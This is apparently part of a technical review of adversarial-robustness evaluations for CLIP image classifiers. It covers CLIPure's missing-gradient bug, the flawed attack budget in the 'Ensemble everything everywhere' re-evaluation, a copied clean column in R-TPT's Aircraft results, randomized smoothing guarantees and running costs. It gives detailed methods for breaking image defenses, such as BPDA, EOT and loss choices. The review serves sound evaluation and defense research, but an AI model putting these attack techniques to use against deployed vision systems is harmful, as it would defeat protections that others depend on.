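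In *TARO* (May 2026), Wesego and Rooshenas restored the link by setting create_graph=True and ran AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Robust accuracy fell to 0.0% for both defenses, from 91.1% for CLIPure-Cos and 88.0% for CLIPure-Diff.

The current version of the CLIPure paper accepts the criticism. A note at the start of the experiments says the results were obtained with `create_graph=False`, which "does not constitute a genuine adaptive attack". The abstract and the main results still give the old figures, so a reader who skips the note would take them as valid.

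In a new appendix, Zhang and colleagues identify two clues that they had missed. On StanfordCars, a dataset of car models, CLIPure-Diff had scored higher at 4/255 than at 2/255. They first blamed the defense's randomness, but now attribute the result mainly to the missing link. They also hadn't run any black-box attacks, which could have beaten the gradient attack and exposed the problem.

They explain why two other purifiers avoided the same problem. DiffPure uses a network that directly outputs the direction in which to move the image, so its code doesn't need to compute a gradient inside the defense. RDC, a classifier that also purifies images, has a hand-written backward pass that treats purification as the identity. The danger is greatest for defenses that optimize something for each image, such as counterattacks and prompt tuning. PyTorch's built-in optimizers also don't record their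 updates for differentiation by default, so anyone attacking a prompt-tuning defense has to write the update by hand or use a differentiable optimizer.

Wesego and Rooshenas checked their own purifier for a similar fault. TARO treats its target image as a constant during each update, which could hide gradients from an attacker. When they stopped treating it as a constant, robust accuracy fell only slightly, from 88.3% to 86.5% with two noise levels and from 88.6% to 87.1% with three. They conclude that TARO's robustness doesn't come from broken gradients. But both tests used PGD with a one-step approximation of the gradient through the purifier, so they couldn't detect errors in the approximation. AutoAttack with gradients through every step had reduced robust accuracy to 71.1% for the version with two noise levels.

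### The error in a single step

For CLIPure-Cos, the effect of the missing link follows from a short calculation, which neither paper includes. Let u be the image embedding and b the embedding of the template "a photo of a.", both with length 1, and let s = u · b. One step with step size η gives

u′ = u + η(b − su) = (1 − ηs)u + ηb

before CLIPure-Cos scales the result back to length 1. If the attacker moves u by a small amount du, keeping its length at 1, the output moves by

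du′ = (1 − ηs)du − η(b · du)u

The faulty attack treats η(b − su) as a constant, so it uses du′ = du. This omits the factor 1 − ηs and the term from the change in s.

The factor is negative when ηs exceeds 1. With s = 0.2 and η = 10, it is −1. For a movement at right angles to b, the second term is zero, so the output moves in the opposite direction to the one the faulty attack assumes. Zhang and colleagues used η = 30, which makes the factor −5, so the same movement shifts the output five times as far as the attack assumes, again in the opposite direction.

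The second term matters when the movement changes s. Let q be the gradient of the classification loss with respect to u′. The correct gradient with respect to u is

(1 − ηs)q − η(u · q)b

while the faulty attack uses q. Consider again the photo of a dog whose similarity to the dog text is 0.03 higher than to the wolf text, with the two texts 0.63 apart. If q has length 1 and points roughly from the dog text to the wolf text, u · q is about −0.05. The correct gradient is then about −q + 0.5b for η = 10 and −5q + 1.5b for η = 30. Its cosine similarity to q is about −0.90 in one case and −0.96 in the other, so the extra term tilts the gradient but doesn't undo the reversal.

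The embedding swings back and forth, and each step reverses the sign again. An even number of reversals cancels out, so this reversal doesn't explain why the attack on all ten steps fails. For a movement at right angles to both u and b, the correct factors for the first two steps, including the rescaling, are −0.17 and −5.6, and their product is 0.95. In the faulty attack, the factors are 0.034 and 0.20, and their product is 0.007. After ten steps, the correct factor is 0.87 and the faulty one is about 0.0000000000006.

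The faulty gradient therefore points roughly the right way but is more than a trillion times too small. In 16-bit arithmetic it would round to zero, leaving the attack no direction. In 32-bit arithmetic its signs could survive, and PGD uses only the signs. Zhang and colleagues describe the gradient as stopping at the purifier's output, which is consistent with either rounding to zero or another break in the code. By itself, the default setting removes only the inner gradient's contribution and leaves the path through u intact.

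A much simpler attack would probably have revealed the weakness of CLIPure-Cos from the start. Its final embedding stays close to plain CLIP's, so images made to fool plain CLIP should usually fool this defense too. BPDA with the whole loop replaced by the identity should also usually work.

### Why more random draws don't help

CLIPure-Cos makes no random choices, so EOT would compute the same wrong gradient every time. CLIPure-Diff adds random noise to the embedding, so an attacker does need EOT there. But averaging over more draws only reduces the variation caused by the noise. It can't restore the missing term, because every gradient in the average lacks it.

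Averaging a faulty gradient over more draws can even make its sign wrong more often. Suppose the correct gradient for one color value averages −0.001, but the faulty one averages +0.001 with a standard deviation of 0.01 across draws. If the noise is roughly normal, a single draw has the wrong sign 54% of the time. Averaging 100 draws raises that to 84%, and averaging 400 raises it to 98%.

Wesego and Rooshenas make the same distinction between random gradients and a broken gradient path, and recommend dealing with both. The evaluator should first fix the random draws and get the gradient right for the resulting deterministic system. Averaging gradients over random draws is useful only after that step.

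### Testing CLIPure without gradients

Zhang and colleagues also repeated their tests with Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, so a missing link can't affect it. They attacked 512 images from each of 13 datasets at 8/255. CLIPure-Cos averaged 3.6%, the same as plain CLIP, but CLIPure-Diff averaged 59.9%.

CLIPure-Diff's accuracy was 59.9% under Square Attack but fell to 0.1% under BPDA, which shows why surviving a black-box attack is weak evidence that a defense works. CLIPure-Diff's noise shifts the scores from one query to the next, so Square Attack may keep useless changes and discard good ones. The 59.9% may indicate how well the defense holds up against an outsider who runs an unmodified Square Attack, but not against someone who can download the model.

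The appendix contradicts itself. Its summary still calls CLIPure-Diff extremely robust and the new state of the art, even though the BPDA result appears a few pages earlier. The appendix also includes a table of results for BPDA with EOT, in which CLIPure-Diff keeps 94.6% and CLIPure-Cos 93.5%. Those figures are incompatible with the 0.1%, so they probably predate the correction.

The comparison with fine-tuned encoders looks wrong too. Zhang and colleagues report that FARE and TeCoA averaged under 4% accuracy against Square Attack, far below CLIPure-Diff. But in that test, both encoders have exactly the same clean accuracy as CLIPure-Cos on all 13 datasets, including 95.5% on CIFAR-10. Elsewhere in the paper, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 77.7% for FARE and 79.6% for TeCoA. The test probably loaded the original CLIP weights instead of the fine-tuned ones. If so, it doesn't show how CLIPure-Diff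 compares with fine-tuning.

### CLIPure as a baseline in later work

Huang and colleagues used CLIPure as a baseline for MANI-Pure in 2025, before the correction. They most likely ran the defense themselves, rather than copying the published figures, and got inflated results of their own. They report a clean accuracy of 93.6% for CLIPure on CIFAR-10, while the CLIPure paper reports 95.2% and 95.6% for its two versions. Their results are also whole multiples of 1/512, which matches their sample of 512 images.

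The table shows their accuracies for CLIPure on CIFAR-10 in percent, with two CLIP encoders and a budget of 8/255.

| Encoder | Clean | PGD with EOT | AutoAttack | BPDA with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 93.6 | 89.1 | 90.0 | 83.0 |
| ResNet50 | 61.3 | 53.7 | 56.8 | 53.3 |

The 90.0% accuracy under AutoAttack is hard to reconcile with the later tests. Huang and colleagues used the standard version of AutoAttack, which counts an image as broken if any of its four attacks succeeds. One of the four is Square Attack, which uses no gradients, so accuracy under AutoAttack should be no higher than under Square Attack alone. On CIFAR-10 at the same budget, Zhang and colleagues measured less than 4% accuracy under Square Attack for CLIPure-Cos and 74.6% for CLIPure-Diff. Huang and colleagues gave AutoAttack 100 iterations, which may explain the discrepancy. If that limit also applied to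 Square Attack, it would have had only about 100 queries per image, far too few for this kind of attack.

The error affects MANI-Pure's main claim. Its abstract reports a 2.15-point improvement in robust accuracy, which equals its lead over CLIPure under AutoAttack. The improvement is therefore over a defense whose robust accuracy is 0.0% under a correct attack.

Carlini and colleagues say that if a defense claimed 99% and later work reduced it to 80%, new papers should list it at 80%, because "the original result is wrong". By this rule, papers should list both versions of CLIPure at 0.0% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Anyone who reruns it as a baseline should first check that the attack reproduces that figure, since the public code may still contain the default setting.

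## Checking that the attack itself is sound

Broken gradients made CLIPure look far more robust than it was. Other mistakes in an attack, such as changing an image by more than the budget allows, make a defense look weaker than it is. In a dispute over a defense for conventional classifiers, the original attack was too weak, and the first attempt at a better one exceeded the budget. In a well-known table of results for CLIP, the attack on one dataset apparently never ran.

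### The multi-resolution self-ensemble

The dispute began in August 2024 with *Ensemble everything everywhere*, in which Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) presented a defense with three parts:

1. Make copies of a 32-pixel-wide image at widths of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels. Add noise, shift each copy by up to three pixels, change its contrast and color slightly, and scale it back up. Stack the copies into one input with 12 color channels instead of 3, and train the network to classify the stack.
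2. Attach a small classifier to each internal layer, so that every layer makes its own prediction. An attack on the final layer barely changed the predictions of most earlier ones.
3. Combine the predictions with a voting rule called CrossMax, which stops any single predictor from dominating.

Suppose an attack on a photo of a dog has fooled predictor A, which gives "dog" a score of 0 and "car" a score of 10. Predictor B gives them 3 and 1, and predictor C gives them 2 and 1. The average scores are 1.7 for dog and 4 for car, so A alone makes the average favor car. CrossMax first subtracts each predictor's highest score from both of its scores, which leaves (−10, 0), (0, −2) and (0, −1) in (dog, car) order. It then subtracts the highest remaining value for each class, which is 0 for both, and takes each class's median. Dog gets 0 and car gets −1, so dog wins. When the predictors are layers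 of the same network, CrossMax uses the third-highest value instead of the median.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported robust accuracies of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255, without training on attacked images. Each figure comes from three combined self-ensembles, built from ResNet152 networks fine-tuned on that dataset. They used CLIP only to generate images from text and to make adversarial images that also fool larger vision-language models, so none of their robustness figures apply to CLIP. Adding the defense to CLIP would mean replacing the encoder's first layer and retraining it.

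The same results table contains lower figures. As it runs, AutoAttack tracks the share of images the classifier still gets right, and on CIFAR-100 that share ended at 37.3%. The 48.2% appears to be the accuracy when the classifier was run again on the attacked images. Because the defense draws new noise each time, an image that fooled it during the attack may not fool it on the next pass. The attacked set also includes unaltered images that the classifier got wrong at the start, and it will get some of those right on the next pass. The best adversarially trained model in the comparison had 42.7%, so whether the defense beats it depends on which figure is used.

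### The re-evaluation

In November 2024, a group unconnected with CLIPure found severe gradient masking in the defense (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*). The first version of their paper, which had fewer authors, reported that an adaptive attack cut robust accuracy to almost zero. That figure was wrong, but the corrected version still reports gradient masking.

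Fort and Lakshminarayanan gave two reasons to think that gradient masking wasn't a problem. They compared variants of CrossMax and concluded that it very probably didn't mask gradients. They also found that attacks on the defended network produced perturbations that looked like the target class to a person, which they expected of a robust model. Zhang and colleagues point out that attacks on an earlier defense, ME-Net, also produced recognizable perturbations, even though ME-Net had little robustness.

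A plot of the loss around an attacked image showed a surface full of spikes, where an attack that follows the gradient easily gets stuck. Fixing the random draws made the surface much smoother, and averaging over many draws removed some of the spikes.

Another way to check an attack is to plant adversarial images for it to find. The tester replaces the network's final layer and trains the new one so that every image has a misclassified neighbor within the budget. An attack that works should then succeed on every image. In this test, the original evaluation's attack succeeded on only 60% of images, so it missed adversarial images known to exist for the other 40%.

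CrossMax itself caused much of the difficulty in attacking the defense. In the example with the dog, the final score for car depends only on predictor C, so the gradient contains no information about how to change B's output. Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a plain average, attacked that version, and ran the resulting images through the real defense. They also averaged gradients over up to 100 random draws per step and replaced cross-entropy with a loss based on the gap between class scores.

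### How the attack exceeded its budget

Stanislav Fort tried to reproduce the near-zero result before a conference in December 2024 and couldn't. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, traces the difference to a bug in the attack.

The attack ran for up to 20 rounds. In each round, PGD kept every color value within 8 levels of its value at the start of the round. But each new round treated the previous round's output as the original image. A color value of 60 could therefore rise to 68 in the first round, 76 in the second and 220 by the twentieth. When Fort replicated the code, the largest change was 15.8 levels after two rounds, 23.6 after three and 30.5 after four.

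Twenty rounds allow a perturbation of 160/255. A budget of 127.5/255 can already turn every image the same gray, so near-zero accuracy at 160/255 is not evidence against a defense. An example in Fort's note reached about 83/255, and the noise is plainly visible.

The re-evaluation's first author confirmed the bug by email, and the senior author, Florian Tramèr, acknowledged it publicly two days later. A corrected version followed in February 2025 and also included a separate attack by Schlarmann, Croce and Hein, who had been evaluating the defense at the same time. The table gives the corrected accuracies in percent at 8/255. Rows four to six each add to the row before.

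| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD on the full defense, 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| Gradients from the version without CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| Averaging over random draws | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| More steps and draws, different loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Best of the two groups' attacks | 10.9 | 13.6 |

Removing CrossMax from the gradient computation lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 21 points, more than any other single step. AutoAttack, which Fort and Lakshminarayanan had relied on, missed most of the adversarial images that the final attack found.

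### What robustness remains

Fort agrees that the defense is somewhat vulnerable to attacks within the budget, but measured more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 14% in the corrected re-evaluation. The two figures may be compatible, because Fort used a stronger version that takes predictions from all 54 layers, while Zhang and colleagues trained their models with the public code. Fort calls the result preliminary and doesn't give the number of images or attack steps in the note.

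Sampling error could also explain some of the gap. Zhang and colleagues tested 100 images and repeated each test ten times. If they used the same 100 images throughout, the repetitions average out the defense's noise but don't reduce the sampling error, which is about 7 points either way at 14% accuracy.

On this evidence, the defense's robust accuracy is about 11% on CIFAR-10 and between 14% and a little over 20% on CIFAR-100, and a better attack could lower all of these figures. The best adversarially trained models in the original comparison reached 73.7% and 42.7%, although those figures come from AutoAttack alone. The re-evaluation didn't cover a version of the defense with some adversarial training, for which Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported 78% and 51%.

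Fort also objects that some successful attacks may not reveal a flaw in the model. During a lecture, Fort showed the audience two attacked images with a short list of possible classes. Most people chose the same classes as the model, labeling a house as a road and a sea as a mountain. If the perturbation changes what people see, counting the result as an error makes the model look worse than it is.

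This could matter for CIFAR images, which are tiny and blurry, at a budget of 8/255. But we can't tell how often it happens from two selected images and a restricted list of answers. Zhang and colleagues found that some of the perturbations in their own adversarial images resembled the new class and others didn't. To settle the question, researchers would have to show people a random sample of successful attacks and let them choose from all the classes.

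### Aircraft in the R-TPT tables

The published results for R-TPT, the defense that tunes the prompt and averages over views, have a much simpler problem. Sheng and colleagues tested it on eight fine-grained datasets. On one of them, Aircraft, which has photos of 100 aircraft models, every method's robust accuracy equals its clean accuracy to the last printed digit. Undefended CLIP with ResNet50 scores 15.7% on both, but the same attack reduces its accuracy to between 0% and 2.6% on the other seven datasets.

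The anomaly also appears with ViT-B/16, ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14, and it remains in the supplement that Sheng and colleagues published with the conference paper. It is a clear sign of a fault because plain CLIP loses no accuracy to an attack aimed directly at it. Matching clean and adversarial accuracy would be weak evidence of a fault for a TeCoA encoder, because images made against plain CLIP hardly affect that encoder on any dataset.

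Later studies confirm that aircraft photos are as easy to attack as any others. The table shows percent accuracy on attacked Aircraft images. The ResNet50 rerun comes from Kim and Um, who used 15 altered copies per image instead of 63. The other two come from Hai and colleagues.

| Encoder, budget | Plain CLIP: published | Plain CLIP: rerun | R-TPT: published | R-TPT: rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
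| ResNet50, 1/255 | 15.7 | 0.0 | 17.5 | 11.0 |
| ViT-B/16, 4/255 | 23.9 | 0.0 | 23.9 | 13.2 |
| ViT-B/32, 4/255 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 19.1 | 9.2 |

Su and Balogh also got 0.0% for plain CLIP on ViT-B/32, and 7.2% for R-TPT over three runs.

The most likely explanation is that Sheng and colleagues classified the clean images twice or copied the clean column. Several of the methods use random views, so unless the random seed was the same, separate runs would rarely agree to a tenth of a point, or about three of the 3,333 test images. *A TPT*, the code for A-TPT, builds on R-TPT's code and uses a single setting, eps, to switch between clean and attacked images. If R-TPT's code works the same way, leaving eps at zero for one dataset would produce this pattern.

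The next table shows how the faulty column affects average robust accuracy in percent. The averages without Aircraft are calculated from the other seven published columns and don't appear in the paper.

| Method | ResNet50: published | ResNet50: without Aircraft | ViT-B/16: published | ViT-B/16: without Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 2.4 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Plain averaging | 41.3 | 44.8 | 33.7 | 35.2 |
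| R-TPT | 45.8 | 49.9 | 41.2 | 43.7 |

Dropping Aircraft raises R-TPT's average because the dataset is hard, and even the inflated figure is below the average for the other seven. Replacing the inflated figure with the 13.2% that Hai and colleagues list lowers the ViT-B/16 average to 39.9%. Their R-TPT results on the other seven datasets are the same as those of Sheng and colleagues. Anyone comparing a new defense with R-TPT should use 39.9% for all eight datasets or 43.7% for the seven without Aircraft.

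The mistake didn't help R-TPT against its competitors. All the methods have similar clean accuracy on Aircraft, so the faulty column shrinks the differences between them. Without that column, R-TPT's lead over plain averaging on ViT-B/16 grows from 7.5 points to 8.6.

### Testing the attack before trusting it

Plain CLIP should get almost nothing right under a working attack. An evaluator should check this for each dataset, since an average can hide a failure. For example, R-TPT's published average of 2.4% for plain CLIP looks normal, but about 2 of those 2.4 points come from Aircraft. To check an adaptive attack, the evaluator can run the same code with the defense switched off. If plain CLIP's accuracy doesn't fall to near zero, the code has a bug.

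The evaluator also needs to measure the perturbation on the final images. Zhang and colleagues recommend saving these images to disk and loading them in a separate script that runs the original defense. That script should also compare every color value with the untouched original and report the largest difference over all images. Checking each attack step isn't enough, because the bug in the re-evaluation passed that check in every round. Checking each step can also raise a false alarm, because the attack by Schlarmann, Croce and Hein by design starts with a limit of three times the budget, then lowers it to twice the budget and finally to the budget itself.

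Saving an adversarial image can change the perturbation, so the file needs a lossless format such as PNG. Even then, pixel values are normally rounded to whole levels from 0 to 255, while PGD often works with fractions. At a budget of 1/255, which is one level, a change of 0.4 levels disappears when the file is saved and a change of 0.6 becomes a full level. The evaluator should classify the saved images with plain CLIP again. If accuracy recovers, the attack depended on fractions of a level that were lost in rounding.

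The perturbation budget can apply to an image before or after it is resized. CLIP enlarges a CIFAR-10 image from 32 to 224 pixels across, so an attacker who perturbs the enlarged version can change 49 times as many values. If the attacker can submit only the small image, the attack should perturb that image and compute gradients through the enlargement.

Normalization is another common source of error. Before an image enters CLIP, the software subtracts an average from each color value and divides by a standard deviation of about 0.27 (with colors scaled from 0 to 1). If the attack code applies a budget of 4/255 after this step, the actual change to the image is only about 1.1/255. The attack will still fool plain CLIP on most images, so the first check may miss the mistake, but measuring the change in the saved images will reveal it.

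Some attacks have no fixed budget. Kim and Um list their Carlini–Wagner attack with a penalty on the total length of the perturbation and no limit per color value. Accuracy under that attack therefore isn't directly comparable to PGD accuracy at 1/255, even if the two results appear side by side. An evaluator can make them comparable by counting an attack as successful only if the final image is within the 1/255 budget.

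It also helps to plot the loss at every step, averaged over a fixed set of images and random draws. On plain CLIP, the loss should climb steeply at first and then level off. A line that stays flat from the start suggests a missing gradient or a budget of zero, and one that jumps up and down suggests noisy gradients or too large a step size. If the attack uses a simplified version of the defense, the evaluator should also plot the complete defense's loss. Zhang and colleagues found that images made against the version without CrossMax raised the full defense's loss more than a direct attack did. The plot can't show whether the attack exceeded its perturbation budget, because larger perturbations also raise the loss.

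The number of images limits how small a difference the test can detect. For an accuracy p measured on n images, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 · √( p(1 − p) / n )

At an accuracy of 50%, the 95% margin of error is 9.8 percentage points for 100 images, 3.1 for 1,000 and 1.0 for 10,000. Fort and Lakshminarayanan measured their 72% on CIFAR-10 with 128 images. Its margin is nearly 8 points, which is too wide to support a ranking among the top three models. Testing two defenses on the same images makes the comparison more precise, because the evaluator can count the images on which they differ.

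Finally, the evaluator should repeat the test with different random seeds, because results can vary with both the attack's starting point and the defense's random draws. Classifying one saved set of attacked images ten times shows the effect of the defense's draws, and rerunning the attack shows the effect of the starting point. For a randomized defense, the attack should include images that the defense misclassified at first, since the defense may classify them correctly on another draw. The final classification should also use a different seed from the attack. Otherwise, the attacker may have optimized against the exact draws that the defense then repeats, and the result will understate how well the defense works when its draws are unpredictable.

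## Guarantees, running costs and what to report

Accuracy under an attack is only an upper bound on robustness. Randomized smoothing gives a lower bound by guaranteeing that no perturbation below a certain size can change the answer. It works at test time and can leave CLIP's weights unchanged, but it needs hundreds of encoder passes per image, and it only covers perturbations far smaller than those most CLIP papers allow.

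### How a vote becomes a guarantee

The defender makes many copies of the image, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, classifies them all and returns the most common class. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets that class. If p is above one half, no perturbation shorter than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the answer. Length here is the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with color values from 0 to 1. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved this result in 2019.

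The proof compares two clouds of noisy images. An attacker who adds δ to the image shifts the whole cloud by ‖δ‖ but doesn't change its shape. If the shift is small compared with σ, the clouds overlap so much that the classifier has to give many of the same answers on both. In the worst case, p falls to

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ )

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and R is 0.32. A perturbation of length 0.2 can reduce the winning class's share from 90% to 68% at worst. The share can't fall to 50% until the length reaches 0.32.

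The argument uses no gradients and makes no assumptions about the classifier, so masked gradients can't inflate the result. The noise must be unpredictable, because an attacker who knew the draws could fit a perturbation to them. The guarantee also applies to an image that someone may already have attacked. If the received image has a radius of 0.32 and the original lies within that distance, both get the same answer. That answer can still be wrong, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the vote classifies correctly with at least a stated radius.

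The defender can't know p exactly, so they estimate it from a limited number of copies and use a lower confidence limit. Even if all n copies agree, the limit at 99.9% confidence is 0.001^(1/n). With σ = 0.25, a unanimous vote of 100 copies therefore certifies a radius of 0.38, 1,000 copies certify 0.62, and 10,000 certify 0.80. Certifying a radius of 0.5 takes at least 301 copies.

### What the radius means per pixel

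Changing all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 color image by the same amount gives a perturbation 388 times as long as changing one value by that amount. A radius of 0.32 therefore covers changing every value by only about 0.2/255, whereas a perturbation at 4/255 can reach a length of 6.1. The problem grows with image size. On a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the same radius would cover about 1.5/255.

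More noise doesn't solve this. With σ = 2, certifying a length of 6.1 would require 99.9% of the noisy copies to agree, but noise twice as large as the color range hides almost all of the picture.

The guarantee is more useful against changes to a small part of the image. A radius of 0.32 covers changing about 6,700 values by one level each, or a single value by about 81 levels.

### Certified results for CLIP

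CLIP is bad at classifying very noisy images, so smoothing needs a denoiser in front of CLIP. *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) takes its denoiser from an image generator. Generators such as DeepFloyd-IF make a small image from a text, then enlarge it with a second diffusion model that uses the small image as a guide. The paper uses this second model as the denoiser and gives it the noisy image both as the picture to clean and as the guide.

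The model is designed for a blurry guide, and a full-size noisy image contains too much fine detail. The correction was to give the model a value for the guide's position in the noising process that was 1.8 times the true one, which made it rely less on that detail. This raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1.0 from 8.4% to 17.6%. The method is described as needing no data, but the factor of 1.8 was chosen using a small subset of ImageNet.

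The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet in percent, with the ViT-B/32 encoder.

| System | CLIP's weights | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing alone | Unchanged | 9.8 | 1.2 |
| With the denoiser | Unchanged | 29.6 | 17.6 |
| With the denoiser tuned to the task | Unchanged | 31.8 | 19.4 |
| With the denoiser and CLIP both tuned | Changed | 34.2 | 20.6 |

The tuning used a few images generated from the class names. Most of the benefit comes from the untuned denoiser, which also kept clean accuracy at 55% to 56%, compared with 58.2% for plain CLIP.

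Choi and colleagues also attacked the fully tuned version, which gives an upper bound on its robust accuracy to go with the certified lower bound. Over eight other datasets, its true robust accuracy lies between 44.5% and 53.7% at radius 0.5, and between 31.4% and 45.0% at radius 1.0. Certified accuracy was much lower on specialized images, at 11.0% for satellite images and 5.8% for photos of skin lesions at radius 0.5. Plain CLIP's clean accuracy is also low on these two tasks.

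None of these figures should appear in the same column as accuracy at 1/255 or 4/255, because even a radius of 1.0 covers changes of only about 0.66/255 per value on a 224 by 224 image.

### Running costs

Su and Balogh timed ATAC, TTC and R-TPT on an RTX A6000 graphics card, using 1,000 images and averaging over six datasets. Zhang and colleagues timed both versions of CLIPure and DiffPure on an RTX 4090, using 100 CIFAR-10 images.

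| System | Card | Milliseconds per image | Relative to CLIP | Hours per million images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | A6000 | 3.6 | 1 | 1.0 |
| ATAC | A6000 | 18.4 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| TTC | A6000 | 20.7 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| R-TPT | A6000 | 916 | 252 | 255 |
| Plain CLIP | RTX 4090 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.1 |
| CLIPure-Cos | RTX 4090 | 0.41 | 1.14 | 0.1 |
| CLIPure-Diff | RTX 4090 | 10 | 28 | 3 |
| DiffPure | RTX 4090 | 2,220 | 6,170 | 617 |

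Plain CLIP took ten times as long in the first test as in the second, so only ratios within a test are comparable, and even those are rough. CLIP's time in the first test had a standard deviation of 1.7 milliseconds across datasets, so ATAC's ratio could plausibly be from 3.5 to 9.4. CLIPure-Diff's ratio comes from a time rounded to 0.01 seconds and could really be between 14 and 42.

ATAC encodes six versions of the image, which is consistent with its running time of about five times CLIP's. R-TPT encodes 64 views, but that explains only part of its running time. Plain CLIP computes the text embeddings once and reuses them for every image, whereas R-TPT changes the prompt and has to run the text encoder again for every class, so it gets slower as the number of classes grows. Using fewer views makes it faster. On an RTX 3090, Sheng and colleagues measured 0.58 seconds per image with 64 views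 and 0.20 seconds with 16.

The time for a gated defense such as TTC also depends on how many images trigger it, so a timing should state that share.

Smoothing takes about as much compute as R-TPT, or more. Certifying a radius of 0.5 with σ = 0.25 takes more than 300 encoder passes, and each noisy copy of the image has to go through the denoiser first. A fine-tuned encoder runs as fast as plain CLIP.

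### Adding a test-time defense to a fine-tuned encoder

A fine-tuned encoder already resists some attacks, and a test-time defense can be added on top. Xing and colleagues added TTC to three encoders fine-tuned on TinyImageNet. The table gives average accuracy in percent over 16 datasets, with attacks at 1/255 computed on the encoder without TTC.

| Encoder | Clean: alone | Clean: with TTC | Robust: alone | Robust: with TTC |
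|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 61.5 | 59.8 | 2.7 | 39.2 |
| FARE | 51.0 | 49.9 | 20.0 | 33.9 |
| PMG-AFT | 42.3 | 41.9 | 28.8 | 30.8 |
| TeCoA | 40.3 | 39.8 | 26.5 | 29.1 |

Plain CLIP with TTC has the best clean and robust accuracy of the four combinations. But the attacker didn't know about TTC, which gives the biggest advantage to the system that relies on TTC most, so the table isn't good evidence against fine-tuning.

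Xing and colleagues attribute the small gains on TeCoA and PMG-AFT to fine-tuning, which makes the embedding respond far less to small pixel changes, including the defender's. The effect is so strong that they had to keep the original encoder to measure the drift for TTC's gate. Using TTC with a fine-tuned encoder therefore needs two encoders in memory, and an adaptive attacker has to fool the fine-tuned one while controlling the drift in the original.

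R-TPT's gain on TeCoA, from 13.1% to 21.7%, comes from a separate test at 4/255. Zhang and colleagues also combined CLIPure with FARE and reported a gain for CLIPure-Diff on 256 ImageNet images. Their attack lacked the same gradient as in their main tests, so the result is not evidence of a real gain.

None of these three tests used a working attack on the whole combination. Su and Balogh leave combining ATAC with fine-tuning to future work. The closest evidence is on conventional classifiers, where Croce and colleagues found that most such combinations did slightly worse than the adversarially trained model alone. TTC's gains on TeCoA and PMG-AFT are no larger than the 2.9 points that Hedge Defense appeared to add before an adaptive attack turned that gain into a loss.

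The baseline to beat is therefore the fine-tuned encoder alone, under a strong attack computed using its own weights. A user can switch the test-time defense off and get that level of robustness with less computation. Combining the defense with the encoder is worth it only if accuracy under an adaptive attack is higher than that baseline.

Zhang and colleagues give useful reference values for FARE and TeCoA, two versions of the larger ViT-L/14 encoder fine-tuned on ImageNet. Over 13 datasets at 4/255, FARE kept 32.4% accuracy and TeCoA 31.9% under AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks. Their clean accuracies were 61.1% and 54.2%, compared with 73.1% for plain CLIP. Neither encoder has an inner loop, so the fault that inflated CLIPure's figures doesn't affect them.

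Fine-tuning can also beat a test-time defense when the attacker knows nothing about the defense. Sheng and colleagues compared R-TPT with fine-tuned ViT-B/32 encoders at 4/255, apparently testing all of them on adversarial images made against plain CLIP. Excluding the faulty Aircraft column, FARE averages 44.7% on these images, R-TPT 39.1% and TeCoA 35.9%. R-TPT is more accurate on clean images, averaging 62.5% compared with 46.9% for FARE.

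### A results table that shows the weak points

A useful table puts the defense-unaware and adaptive results side by side and includes a fine-tuned encoder. The example below uses Su and Balogh's figures for ViT-B/32 at 4/255. The accuracies are percentages averaged over the six datasets in their adaptive tests.

| System | Clean | Attack on the encoder alone | Best attack on the whole system | Seconds per 1,000 images |
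|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 60.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.6 |
| PMG-AFT | 34.1 | 7.6 | 7.6 | Same as CLIP |
| TTC | 54.7 | 16.5 | 1.1 | 20.7 |
| R-TPT | 56.8 | 28.6 | Not tested | 916 |
| ATAC | 57.3 | 79.7 | 7.7 | 18.4 |

Plain CLIP and PMG-AFT consist only of the encoder, so each has the same robust accuracy in both columns. ATAC leads PMG-AFT by 72 points in one column and matches it in the other. Leaving a cell empty keeps readers from treating 28.6% as R-TPT's accuracy against an informed attacker.

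The "best attack" column should combine all the attacks image by image, including the one on the encoder alone. If a defense comes with a guarantee, certified accuracy should have its own column, with the radius and the number of noisy copies.

Averages can hide large losses of clean accuracy. R-TPT loses 3.4 points on average in this table, but on EuroSAT it drops from 42.6% to 21.8%, while on StanfordCars it gains almost 10 points. A table should therefore include the worst loss on any one dataset. Readers also need the following details to repeat or judge the test:

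- the encoder, the fine-tuning data if any, and the defense's settings, which should be the same in every column
- the budget, the image size at which it applies, and the largest change measured on the saved images
- each attack's loss, steps, restarts and random draws, and which model supplied the gradients
- the number of images per dataset and the variation between seeds
- the graphics card, the batch size, and whether the timing includes loading the images

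### Choosing a defense

How much clean accuracy to give up depends on how often attacks occur. If a share q of the images is attacked and every mistake costs the same, a defense pays off when

q > clean loss / (clean loss + robust gain)

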